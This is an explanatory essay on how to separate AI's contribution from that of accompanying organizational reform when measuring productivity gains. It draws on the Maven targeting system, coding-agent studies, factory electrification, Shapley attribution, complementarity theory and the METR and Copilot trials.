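# Separating AI's contribution from organizational change when measuring its impact

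## What changes when an organization adopts AI

An organization that adopts artificial intelligence (AI) usually rewrites procedures, retrains people and connects new sources of data at about the same time. If results then improve, the improvement reflects the combined effect of the AI and these other changes, and working out how much the AI contributed requires further evidence or assumptions. Organizational reform means the changes in procedures, roles, staffing, training, incentives or data systems that an organization makes around the time it adopts AI.

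In the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*. The corps used the Maven Smart System, which applies computer vision to sensor data to help soldiers pick out targets. The corps also had satellite imagery that army units normally struggle to get, replaced a manual approval process with a digital one, and practiced in a series of exercises. Probasco set out to explain how the corps and its contractors built the system. She does not separate the AI's contribution from that of the other changes, but she calls the work "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one".

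The question came up again in 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, links Maven to the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Katrina Manson, who has written about the program, said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that this figure "doesn't have to be because of AI". A first-day count also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how long planners have worked on the target list.

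### What arrives with the model

The Maven case is useful for listing what tends to come along with a model, because nearly everything on the list was there.

- Data pipelines. The army staffs that coordinate artillery and air strikes did not have easy access to images from commercial and military satellites. Maven gave it to them.
- Redesigned procedures. A strike request used to make its way by hand from analysts to commanders to firing units, with plenty of room for error. The corps moved the whole chain onto one system.
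- Training. Engineers from the software companies sat beside soldiers during exercises, taught them the system and wrote down what annoyed them.
- New staff. Some of those engineers went abroad with the corps. In companies the change shows up in hiring: at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, junior posts now make up a smaller share of technical hiring, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*.
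- Management attention. A deputy secretary of defense set up the original Maven team by memo in 2017, and two successive commanders of the corps backed the work. Attention can also take a rougher form. A recruiter told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that some companies are replacing 20 to 30% of their executives because they "can't make the jump into AI".
- Incentives. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the project's leaders on how efficient targeting became. He did not judge them on software milestones.

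Several of these changes could have raised performance without any algorithm. Analysts will find more if they can get satellite pictures quickly, and a team will probably become more efficient if a general grades it on efficiency. Even the software is only partly AI. AI highlights the images an analyst should look at, while ordinary workflow software passes requests up the chain of command.

The same pattern appears in companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around the AI. Anthropic sells Claude and was interviewing its own customers, so this is weak evidence of how large the gains were. It is much better evidence that AI adoption and organizational change happen together, since neither side had an obvious reason to invent the reorganizing.

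### Model, user and organization

People discussing AI's impact often conflate three quantities. Model capability is how well a model does on a test, such as the share of programming problems it solves. User gain is how much better or faster a person does a task with the model's help. Organizational gain is the change in what the whole organization delivers, such as finished software, treated patients or correctly identified targets.

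How much a user gains from AI depends on the user and the task, so a high test score is not enough to establish it. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) gathers some of the evidence. Among customer-support agents at a software company, access to generative AI raised productivity by 15% on average, by about 36% for novices, and hardly at all for the most experienced. In an experiment with management consultants, AI improved work on tasks within its abilities. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those without it.

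An AI tool can make individual users faster without making the organization more productive. Suppose a new software feature takes 100 hours, 20 of which go into writing code. A tool that doubles coding speed saves 10 hours, so the team can finish about 11% more features in the same time. But if the code written with the tool is harder to check and reviewers need 10 more hours per feature, the team finishes no more features than before, even though every programmer can accurately report coding twice as fast.

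In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using records from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. After firms adopted AI coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) rose by 23%. The number of tasks that firms completed and put into use showed no statistically detectable increase. Code review was the bottleneck, as reviews took longer, more submissions needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The estimates rule out an increase in output above 12%, but firms may still have had a smaller gain that many would value, such as 8%. The records also end in March 2026, so they don't capture any later changes.

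Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang also found that the gains from AI shrank from one stage to the next, in research that MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarizes. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by as much as 180%, but they started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases than developers without the tools. More apps reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. This last result is harder to interpret than the others, because demand for apps may be limited however good the new ones are.

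Phanish Puranam, who teaches organization design at the business school INSEAD, argues in The National that organizations create value through tasks that depend on one another. A person doing a task also catches odd cases, carries information from one stage to the next and answers for mistakes. A company that hands the task to AI has to find another way to get these things done. Cho and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula, in which an organizational factor between 0 and 1 determines how much of the AI's capability becomes productivity. The factor is the product of two numbers, one for how well the hierarchy lets AI expertise reach the people doing the work and the other for whether those people have good reason to use it properly. The formula is an assumption in a position paper, not an estimate, but it shows why two firms with the same AI model can get very different results.

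Conversely, an organization that redesigns its work may gain more than its members do individually. For example, no test of Maven's vision algorithms would have led anyone to predict a hundredfold difference in staff.

### The terms of measurement

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads chest scans, and the average wait for a report falls from ten hours to six. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the four-hour drop to the AI. But perhaps the hospital also hired two more radiologists that month. The hiring would then be a confounder, a change that affects the result and coincides with the AI's adoption but isn't caused by it, so its effect can be mistaken for the AI's.

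The hospital wants to know how long patients would have waited in the same months, with the same new radiologists, if it had never bought the system. This is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the change being evaluated. Nobody can observe it, so every method of measuring AI's effect uses a stand-in, and the methods differ mainly in how believable the stand-in is.

A before-and-after comparison uses the past as a stand-in for what would have happened without AI. Wilmers and colleagues tracked the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. Because the study followed the same people, hiring better employees cannot explain the rise. But the employees had also gained experience and may have been working under different procedures, either of which could have affected their output.

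Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. They assume that all of these firms would have followed similar paths if none had adopted the tools. They defend this assumption by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, plausibly for reasons unrelated to growth. This defense is reasonable, but if firms typically reorganize their teams in the same month they adopt the tools, the comparison measures the combined effect of the tools and the reorganization.

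A randomized trial, such as the consultant experiment, assigns AI to people by chance. The group with AI and the group without it should therefore be alike on average in everything else, including talent and enthusiasm, which makes the group without it a good stand-in for the counterfactual. But giving AI to some consultants and not to others shows only how it affects a consultant's work on the tasks in the trial, not how it would affect a consultancy that had reorganized around AI.

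Such comparisons aim to measure uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. The 15% figure for customer-support agents is the uplift for those agents in that company. Treating it as a property of the model confuses the users' gain with the model's capability.

### Electric motors and computers

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the slow payoff from computers with that from electricity, and his comparison is now the standard precedent for AI.

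A nineteenth-century factory typically ran on one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to each machine. The first factories to electrify mostly swapped the engine for a motor and kept the shafts and belts (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. For plants that needed a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper.

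The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could occupy one light, single-story building, arrange its machines in the order the work required, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that US manufacturing output, relative to the capital and labor used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

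People usually cite factory electrification to show that a new technology pays off once organizations rearrange themselves around it, but David and Wright also point to changes in the labor market. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labor scarce, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and workers changed jobs less often. These changes were largely independent of electricity, and David and Wright call a narrowly technological explanation of the productivity surge inadequate. They do find that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more, so electric motors surely contributed. Still, the labor market changes confound this favorite precedent for separating a technology's effect from the effects of the changes around it.

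The computer is the other precedent. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* on July 12, 1987, as Reed College's *Case of the Day* records. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, and Puranam, like many others, concludes that companies first had to learn to redesign their work. Commentators now say much the same of AI. Peck cites an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, in which revenue per worker and profit margins were flat at large US companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. One would expect such flat figures whether large gains still depended on reform or the gains were simply small, and the precedents can't be used to tell which is the case.

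### Who needs the answer

Buyers are the first who need to separate AI's contribution from that of organizational change. At a dinner for human-resources executives that Peck describes, one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. A company that credits the software with gains that came from new procedures will buy more licenses and be disappointed. If it credits the procedures alone, it may cancel a tool they depend on.

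If one hospital gets good results from a diagnostic system after retraining its staff and rebuilding its records, a regulator has to decide whether to approve the system for hospitals that have done neither. Forecasters have to predict which gains will spread and how fast. A gain that comes from the model alone can reach every customer on the day of release, but one that requires the organization to change spreads only as fast as organizations change, which took decades with electric motors.

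AI developers need to measure AI's contribution to their own work because some of their safety thresholds depend on how much AI speeds up their research. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic produced more code per person as AI agents spread through the company. Over the same period, the company was also changing whom it hired, and its employees were starting to build tools to track what the agents did.

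## The logic of dividing credit between AI and reform

The comparisons for Anthropic's code output and the Army's 20-person targeting cell share a limitation, because each is between an organization that had neither the AI nor the new way of working and one that had both. Nobody knows how the corps would have done with its new procedures and no Maven, or with Maven and its old procedures, and any division of the credit depends on those two results.

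### Four combinations

Y(m, o) is the result, where m is 1 if the organization has the AI and 0 if it doesn't, and o is 1 if it has reformed and 0 if it works in the old way. The hospital that bought a scan-reading system serves as an example, with invented numbers. Its radiologists report on 100 chest scans a day. The AI drafts a report for each scan. The reform is a sorting desk, where a technician sends difficult scans to senior radiologists and simple ones to a fast queue. Daily output under each combination is as follows.

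| | Old organization | Reformed organization |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 115 |
| AI | 110 | 160 |

Drafts save little time when simple and difficult scans arrive in a jumble, because a radiologist has to check every draft with the same care. They save much more in a queue of simple scans. The differences between the cells have names:

- AI-only effect: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 10
- Reform-only effect: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 15
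- AI effect under reform: Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = 45
- Joint effect: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 60
- Interaction: 60 − 10 − 15 = 35

The interaction is also the AI's effect in the reformed hospital (45) minus its effect in the old one (10). A positive interaction therefore means that the AI has a larger effect after the reform.

Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, set out this way of thinking for experiments that combine several changes, a method that began in agriculture. Each cell holds a potential outcome, the result the hospital would get under that combination whether or not it tries it. A hospital can be in only one cell at a time, so the other three are counterfactuals. Experiments that put different hospitals in different cells can estimate all four outcomes, but most organizations have only the 100 and the 160.

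Published figures for the same four cells can differ because there is more than one way to define the effects. Under the formula in *On finite-population Bayesian inferences for 2ᴷ factorial designs with binary outcomes* (2018), the AI has a "main effect" of 27.5, the average of 10 and 45, and the interaction is 17.5, half the figure above. A regression that codes each change as 0 or 1 would give 10 for the AI and 35 for the interaction. The paper also states two assumptions behind the cells: each treatment comes in only one version, and treating one unit doesn't affect another.

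Both assumptions are harder to defend for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (Wang and Wu, 2025) concludes that different AI capabilities need different organizational processes, so "AI present" may cover several different situations. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used census data on tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses and found that productivity gains at one plant spilled over to other plants of the same firm. A plant without AI is therefore a poor guide to what its firm would have looked like without AI.

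Y also has to measure the same thing in every cell. If the reformed hospital starts counting scans that nobody read, part of the rise to 160 comes from the change in counting. Cho and colleagues make the related point that a company whose targets are things AI does well, such as producing documents, may record a large gain, while a company that values other things may record almost none.

### Dividing the gain of 60

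Suppose the hospital's board asks how much of the gain came from the AI. An accountant who counts the AI first goes from 100 to 110 and then to 160, crediting 10 to the AI and 50 to the reform. One who counts the reform first credits 15 to the reform and 45 to the AI. Both calculations are correct, but the software vendor would presumably prefer the second and the management consultant the first, because the interaction is credited to whichever change is counted last. The AI's share of the gain is 17% if it is counted first and 75% if it is counted last.

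A common compromise is the Shapley average, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. It averages each player's contribution over every possible order. The AI gets (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5 and the reform gets (50 + 15) / 2 = 32.5. With two changes, each change gets its separate effect plus half the interaction.

The case for this average is that it is the only rule that meets three conditions, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole gain and that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Symmetry means that renaming the players makes no difference. Linearity means that when two games are combined, such as the morning and evening shifts, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

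These are sensible conditions for a fair division, but they are not facts about the hospital. The average gives both orders equal weight, even if the hospital made the changes in only one of them, and it splits the interaction equally. The four numbers don't show that the AI and the sorting desk contributed equally to the 35 extra scans, and it is hard to say what such a finding would mean. Someone else could reasonably divide the interaction in proportion to the separate effects, which would give the AI 24 scans in total and the reform 36.

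The Shapley shares also depend on how one lists the changes. Suppose the reform consisted of a sorting desk and a training course, each useless without the other. If the accountant enters them as two items, there are six possible orders, and the AI's average falls from 27.5 to 21.7 even though nothing at the hospital has changed. For these reasons the Shapley average is a convention, and a report that uses it should also give the four cells, or whatever estimates of them exist.

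AI researchers have used the same method on progress in their own field. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) divided improvements in image recognition among better algorithms, more computing power and more data. Their model was nonlinear, so they couldn't read the shares directly off its coefficients. Because a change of scale can change the shares, they repeated the calculation in log odds and got similar answers. In the hospital example, measuring growth in percent instead of scans only lowers the AI's share from 46% to 45%.

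*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) applied the method to text. It attributed to better algorithms about 41% of the improvement between a language model from 2012 and one from 2016, but only about 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer (the design behind most current language models) and GPT-3. Both figures may be right for their own pair of models, but neither measures the contribution of algorithms in general. Ho and colleagues say the analysis only weakly supports their view that computing power has mattered more.

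### Changes that reinforce each other

Economists call two changes complements if each is worth more when the other is made too. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts did much to establish this idea in the study of organizations. Their 1990 paper, *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, examined factories that were replacing mass production with more flexible production, with advanced equipment, quick responses to the market and new forms of organization. Their model of an optimizing firm reproduced many of these patterns. McElheran and colleagues cite that paper and the pair's *Complementarities and fit* (1995) for the argument that firms tend to adopt practices in clusters.

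An essay on Japanese companies contains the most accessible version of the theory. The test that Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give for complements comes down, in the hospital, to a comparison of two differences:

Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) ≤ Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

The AI adds 10 without the sorting desk and 45 with it, so the two are complements. If the desk makes the AI more valuable, the AI must make the desk more valuable by the same amount. Here that amount is 35, since the desk adds 15 without the AI and 50 with it. The theory doesn't require smooth curves or divisible quantities, so it applies to a sorting desk, which a hospital either sets up or doesn't.

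Sensible experiments can mislead when two changes strongly complement each other. In a variant of the example, the AI alone lowers output to 95, because staff waste time on drafts they can't trust, and the sorting desk alone lowers it to 90, but both together still give 160. A hospital that tries either change by itself will see a loss and may well give up. Its measurement of the AI-only effect, −5, would be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the AI can't raise output.

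Milgrom and Roberts used this reasoning to explain why firms outside Japan often gained little from copying single features of Japanese companies, while some that copied many features at once did well. They offered it as an interpretation and did not formally test it. But it also fits the factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.

Changes can also weaken each other's effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing power improvements in the design and training of language models save. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that a modern model should need 21.7 times less computing power than an older design, but when the improvements were tested together, the saving was 7.9-fold. Similarly, if drafts and sorting both removed the same delay at the hospital, output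 with both might be only 118. The AI would then be credited with 10 if counted first and 3 if counted last.

Whether two changes count as complements can depend on whether their effects are added or multiplied. Suppose one change alone raises a baseline of 100 to 110, and the other alone raises it to 115. Adding the gains gives 125, while multiplying them gives 126.5. If both changes together gave 126, they would count as complements on the additive scale but not on the multiplicative one. A claim that AI and reform "reinforce each other" means little when the interaction is this small.

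### Why company data rarely settle it

If AI and reform are complements, a well-informed manager will usually adopt both or neither. This leaves few firms with only one of the two, and those are the firms a researcher most needs. Klein (2007) explains in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* that when practices come in clusters, it is hard to estimate what any one of them adds.

More data would not be enough. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, point out that firms choose their practices for reasons that researchers can't see, and that these reasons may be related to how well the practices work. Suppose there is no interaction, so that both changes together would give 125 scans a day, but well-run hospitals handle 20 more scans a day whatever they do, and only they make both changes. A researcher would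 see 145 scans a day at the hospitals that made both changes and report an interaction of 20.

The bias may be upward or downward, so lowering every estimate won't correct for it. Athey and Stern show that its direction depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns to each practice are correlated.

*Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* (Masschelein and Moers, 2020) compares two standard tests of whether two practices complement each other. A performance test checks whether firms with both practices do better than the separate effects would predict. An adoption test (the paper's term is "demand specification") checks whether firms that adopt one practice tend to adopt the other, after allowing for their circumstances.

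The performance test works only if many firms have chosen badly, because only their mistakes show how the unpopular combinations perform. If every firm picked its best combination, the performance figures would contain no information about the practices. The adoption test instead requires firms to choose well enough for their choices to reflect what works.

Masschelein and Moers simulated samples of 300 firms, each of which tried between 2 and 64 random combinations and kept the best. The adoption test worked well even when firms had tried few combinations. The performance test produced too many false positives however many combinations firms had tried, and it lost power to detect real complements as firms chose better. This is a problem for research on AI, because the usual advice is to use the performance test for new technologies, where firms are still experimenting. Both tests also fail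 if an unmeasured factor makes both practices more attractive.

The timing of adoption is also weak evidence about whether AI and reorganization are complements. According to *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000), a firm that pays a fixed cost for each upgrade may make two upgrades at different dates even if they are extremely strong complements. If a company buys AI one year and reorganizes two years later, the delay is therefore not evidence against complementarity.

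Athey and Stern's remedy is to find something outside the firm's control that pushes it toward one practice but is unrelated to how much the practice would help it. Ideally, each practice has its own push, and the researcher estimates the adoption decisions and their effect on productivity together. *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay* uses regional differences in how steeply Canadian income tax rises with income. Steeper taxes make bonuses less attractive but needn't affect who makes decisions inside a firm. The study found that performance pay and decentralized decision-making are complements.

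For AI, the slow security checks that Chen and Stratton relied on might be one such push. It is harder to think of an equivalent for reform. A merger or a new law can force a company to reorganize, but it will probably change much else as well.

### Confounder, mediator or condition

Even if a hospital knew all four numbers, it could not determine the effect of buying the AI without also knowing why it reformed.

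If the hospital had to set up the sorting desk anyway because of a merger, the desk is a confounder. Output would have been 115 without the AI, so the AI's effect is 45. A before-and-after comparison would give 60 because it includes the desk's effect, overstating the AI's effect by 15.

Now suppose that the hospital set up the desk only because the new system led its managers to rethink how scans reach radiologists. The desk is then a mediator, meaning that the AI brought it about and part of the AI's effect passes through it. Without the AI, output would have stayed at 100, so the AI's effect is the full 60. An analyst who "controls for" the reform will understate this effect, reporting 45, or 10 if she compares only hospitals that kept the old procedure.

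Real cases often lie between these two. If the hospital was certain to reform once it had the AI, and would have reformed without it with probability p, the expected effect of the AI is 60 − 15p. When p is 0.5, this is 52.5. Because output data can't show p, it has to be estimated from evidence about the organization's plans, such as old budgets and board minutes.

Milgrom and Roberts' theory gives a reason to expect mediation. When one of several complements becomes cheaper, a firm does more of it. This raises the value of the others, and doing more of those raises the value of the first. Cheaper AI should therefore cause some reform by itself. But the same theory implies that cheaper reform should cause some AI adoption, so finding the two together doesn't show which came first.

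McElheran and colleagues had to deal with both roles in one study. Factories that used AI had typically invested in digital systems and cloud computing beforehand, so the researchers controlled for those investments to avoid crediting AI with their effects. They also found that older plants that adopted AI let some management routines lapse, such as monitoring production targets, which accounted for about a third of those plants' early productivity losses. Controlling for these routines too would have left that share of the losses out of AI's estimated effect.

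A sensible rule of thumb is to adjust for changes made before the AI arrived, but not for those made after. This can fail when an organization changes in anticipation of the AI. For example, a hospital that signs a contract in January for a system arriving in June may reorganize in March to get ready, in which case the AI caused a reform that came before it.

Analysts sometimes also ask how much of the 60 came through the reform. The answer again depends on the order in which the two changes are counted. If the AI's direct effect is measured in the old organization, it is 10, and the other 50 came through the reform. If it is measured in the reformed organization, the direct effect is 45, and only 15 came through the reform.

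Reform can also change the size of the AI's effect. The AI adds 10 in the old hospital and 45 in the reformed one, regardless of what caused the reform.

Cho and colleagues sometimes say that organizational factors "moderate" AI's effect, which would make them conditions, and sometimes that they "mediate" it. A flat structure that existed before the company adopted AI can moderate AI's effect but can't mediate it. If AI led the company to remove layers of management, the flat structure may do both.

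Conditions other than organizational ones can also change the size of a saving. With the same algorithms, the 7.9-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues measured rose to 29-fold when they set a more demanding performance target, which takes more computing power to reach.

### When the reform cannot exist without the AI

In the example so far, a technician can sort scans without any AI, so the reform-only cell has a value. Under a more radical reform, the AI clears every scan it rates as plainly normal, nobody looks at those scans again, and radiologists read only the rest. This procedure can't exist without the AI, so Y(0,1) is undefined, and so are the reform-only effect, the AI effect under reform, the interaction and the Shapley average. The hospital can still report that the AI alone brought 10 and that the two changes together brought 60.

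This is different from a cell that merely lacks data. Experimenters often skip some combinations to save money, and *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) covers such designs. Experimenters usually fill the gaps by assuming that certain interactions are negligible. Assuming no interaction at the hospital would make the missing cell 150, which would mean that a procedure that can't run without AI raises output by 50 without it.

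Other ways of filling the cell are less absurd, but they give different results. If a hospital without the AI went back to its old routine, it would report on 100 scans, and the Shapley average would give the AI 35 and the reform 25. If it followed the new procedure exactly while unread scans piled up, output would fall to 40, and the AI would get 65 and the reform −5. If it used the nearest workable procedure, the technician's sorting desk, the split would again be 27.5 for the AI and 32.5 for the reform. The AI's share thus ranges from 27.5 to 65, depending on what one assumes about a hospital that nobody would run.

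The theory of complements doesn't help here either. Milgrom and Roberts allow for one change being a prerequisite for another, as when a factory can't widen its product range without flexible machines. But each of the three remaining cells (100, 110 and 160) adds one change to the cell before it. With cells ordered this way, their condition for complements holds whatever the numbers are, so calling the AI and the reform complements is true but uninformative.

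A skeptic can conclude that "how much was due to AI?" has no single answer in such a case. The question presupposes that each change made a separately measurable contribution, but 50 of the 60 extra scans required both changes. Removing the AI would lose all 60 scans and removing the reform would lose 50, so the losses add up to 110, which is more than the total gain. Giving the AI all the credit because the procedure depends on it would ignore that the procedure raised the gain from 10 scans to 60.

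The skeptic is right about shares, but few decisions require them, so the AI's effect may still be knowable. Three more specific questions can be answered even without data on a group that reformed without AI.

If the supplier withdrew the model tomorrow, the loss would be the difference between 160 scans a day and whatever the hospital could manage afterwards. This may be less than the original 100, since the hospital may have let radiologists go and its staff may be out of practice. If it could manage only 85, it would lose 75 scans a day, although adopting the package added only 60.

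An evaluator can test whether a different model would do better, because both models can run the new procedure. If a newer model raised the result from 160 to 170 with the same staff and procedure, the extra 10 would be due to the model.

Another hospital that installs the system but keeps its old procedure should expect about 10, while one that adopts the whole package can hope for 60 if its patients, staff and scanners are similar.

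The answer to each of these questions depends heavily on its baseline. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in algorithms can look exponential against one reference algorithm and nonexistent against another. The table matches common questions to the effects that answer them, using the example of the hospital with the technician's sorting desk, where all four cells exist.

| Practical question | Effect that answers it | In the example |
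|---|---|---|
| Should we buy the AI and change nothing else? | AI-only effect | 10 |
| Should we reorganize without buying the AI? | Reform-only effect | 15 |
| We have already reorganized. Is the AI worth adding? | AI effect under reform | 45 |
| We already have the AI. Is it worth reorganizing? | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 50 |
| Should we do both? | Joint effect | 60 |
| How much do we gain by combining them? | Interaction | 35 |
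| What did buying the AI lead to, if we would have reformed anyway? | AI effect under reform | 45 |
| What did buying the AI lead to, if it caused the reform? | Joint effect | 60 |
| What would we lose if the model were gone? | Current output minus output under the best available fallback | 45 if the sorting desk carries on as before |
| Should we switch to another model? | Difference between the two models in the current organization | Requires a trial of the second model |
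| What should another hospital expect? | AI-only effect if it keeps its old procedure, joint effect if it copies the package | 10 or 60, if the hospitals are alike |
| How should we split a bonus between the software team and the reform team? | Any rule both teams accept, such as the Shapley average | 27.5 and 32.5 |

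## Experiments that vary the AI, the organization or both

Company records contain few cases of some combinations of AI and reorganization, but an experimenter can create them by deciding who gets the AI and who reorganizes. Most experiments still cover only two of the four combinations. The usual design gives AI to some people and not others while the organization stays the same, which measures the effect of AI alone. Other experiments give everyone the AI and vary how people work, which measures what reorganization adds once the AI is in place. Measuring the interaction between AI and reorganization requires a trial that includes all four combinations.

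### Developers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to METR (2026), with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39%.

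The developers, projects and review rules were the same in both conditions, so the organization did not vary. The 19% is therefore a fairly clean measure of the effect of AI alone. It applies to experienced developers using early-2025 tools on projects that presumably had not yet been reorganized to suit AI.

METR started another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time per task with AI was −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still interprets the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, mainly because METR has reasons to think the estimates understate the speedup.

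The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, since the two estimates would be a little over two standard errors apart if they were independent. But it doesn't measure how much the models improved, because only some of the original developers returned, METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and the tasks and working habits had changed along with the tools.

### Losing the comparison group

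METR thinks the estimates are too low because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

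A hypothetical example shows how much a trial can be biased when developers choose which tasks to submit. A developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut her total from 80 hours to 40. If she submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will find a saving of 10% instead of 50%. METR thinks the bias is limited because selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, but in this example withholding a fifth of the tasks hides most of the effect.

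Some developers also dropped tasks after the random assignment. They were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those. If the dropped tasks were the long ones, the study underestimates the average time without AI.

Time became hard to record because developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited. Suppose a developer supervises three agents at once for two hours, each on a different task. If she logs two hours for each task, the records show six hours of work and hide most of the gain. If she logs only the time she spent on each task, she has to guess how she divided her attention.

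METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and the missing developers and tasks support this view. It isn't obvious which way other problems bias the estimates. Some developers said that code quality or the amount of testing and documentation differed between the two conditions. Some also switched to kinds of tasks that AI does well once they had agents. An hour saved on such a task may be worth less than an hour saved on the work they would otherwise have done.

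Even full cooperation would not have restored the original comparison. In early 2025, a developer without AI was probably working much as usual. By the end of the year, many developers had built their habits around AI agents, and one compared going without them to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In terms of the four cells, the trial had moved from the old organization toward the reformed one, because it now compared work with and without AI among people who had already reorganized their own work. In the hospital example, AI added 10 scans in the old organization and 45 in the reformed one. Part of the effect measured in the later trial may also reflect lost practice at working unaided. A larger speed-up in that trial could therefore come from better models, changed habits or both.

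METR is considering several changes to its study design, each with a drawback. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they could use AI, but more people would refuse to join and the estimates would be less precise. Having researchers set the tasks would prevent developers from choosing them at all, but would lose the realism of developers' own work. More people might comply in short, intensive, better-paid experiments, but these would still measure a brief period without AI among people who are used to having it.

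### Email and meetings at 66 firms

Refusals were less of a problem when the AI tool was new to everyone. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms ran a trial with 7,137 office workers. They gave a randomly chosen half Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds generative AI to email, documents and video meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used activity logs to compare the two groups over six months.

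Workers with access spent 1.3 hours less on email each week, from an average of 11.7, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 hours. Regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. The researchers in effect divided the average saving by the share of workers who became regular users because they had access, which was a little over a third. This method assumes that access had no effect on everyone else, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved some time.

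Time in video meetings did not fall, although workers used Copilot most in meetings. The estimate for workers with access is an increase of about 5 minutes a week, with an interval from half a minute less to 10 minutes more. This rules out any substantial cut in meeting time during the trial.

Dillon and colleagues think the difference comes from coordination. A worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but she needs her colleagues to agree to shorter meetings. Some of the other results fit this explanation. For example, workers were the main author of about as many documents as before, so teams do not seem to have reassigned the writing.

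Regular users finished documents with several authors about 73 hours sooner, cutting the usual time by a quarter, but documents they wrote alone took as long as ever. One might have expected the reverse if coordination were the main obstacle. Dillon and colleagues suggest that shared documents take longer and so leave more time to save, and that people may be comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits, which they can do without anyone's agreement. The interval for the 73-hour saving is wide, from about 18 to 127 hours.

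AI may also have made meetings more useful, so that people moved other work into them instead of cutting them short. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, favors this explanation. It found as many firms with significant falls in meeting time as with significant rises. Firms may have changed in opposite directions, but chance would produce a similar pattern, because testing 66 firms at the usual threshold yields about three false positives, split evenly between falls and rises on average. Time in recurring meetings did not change either, which is some evidence against the idea that people were using meetings in new ways.

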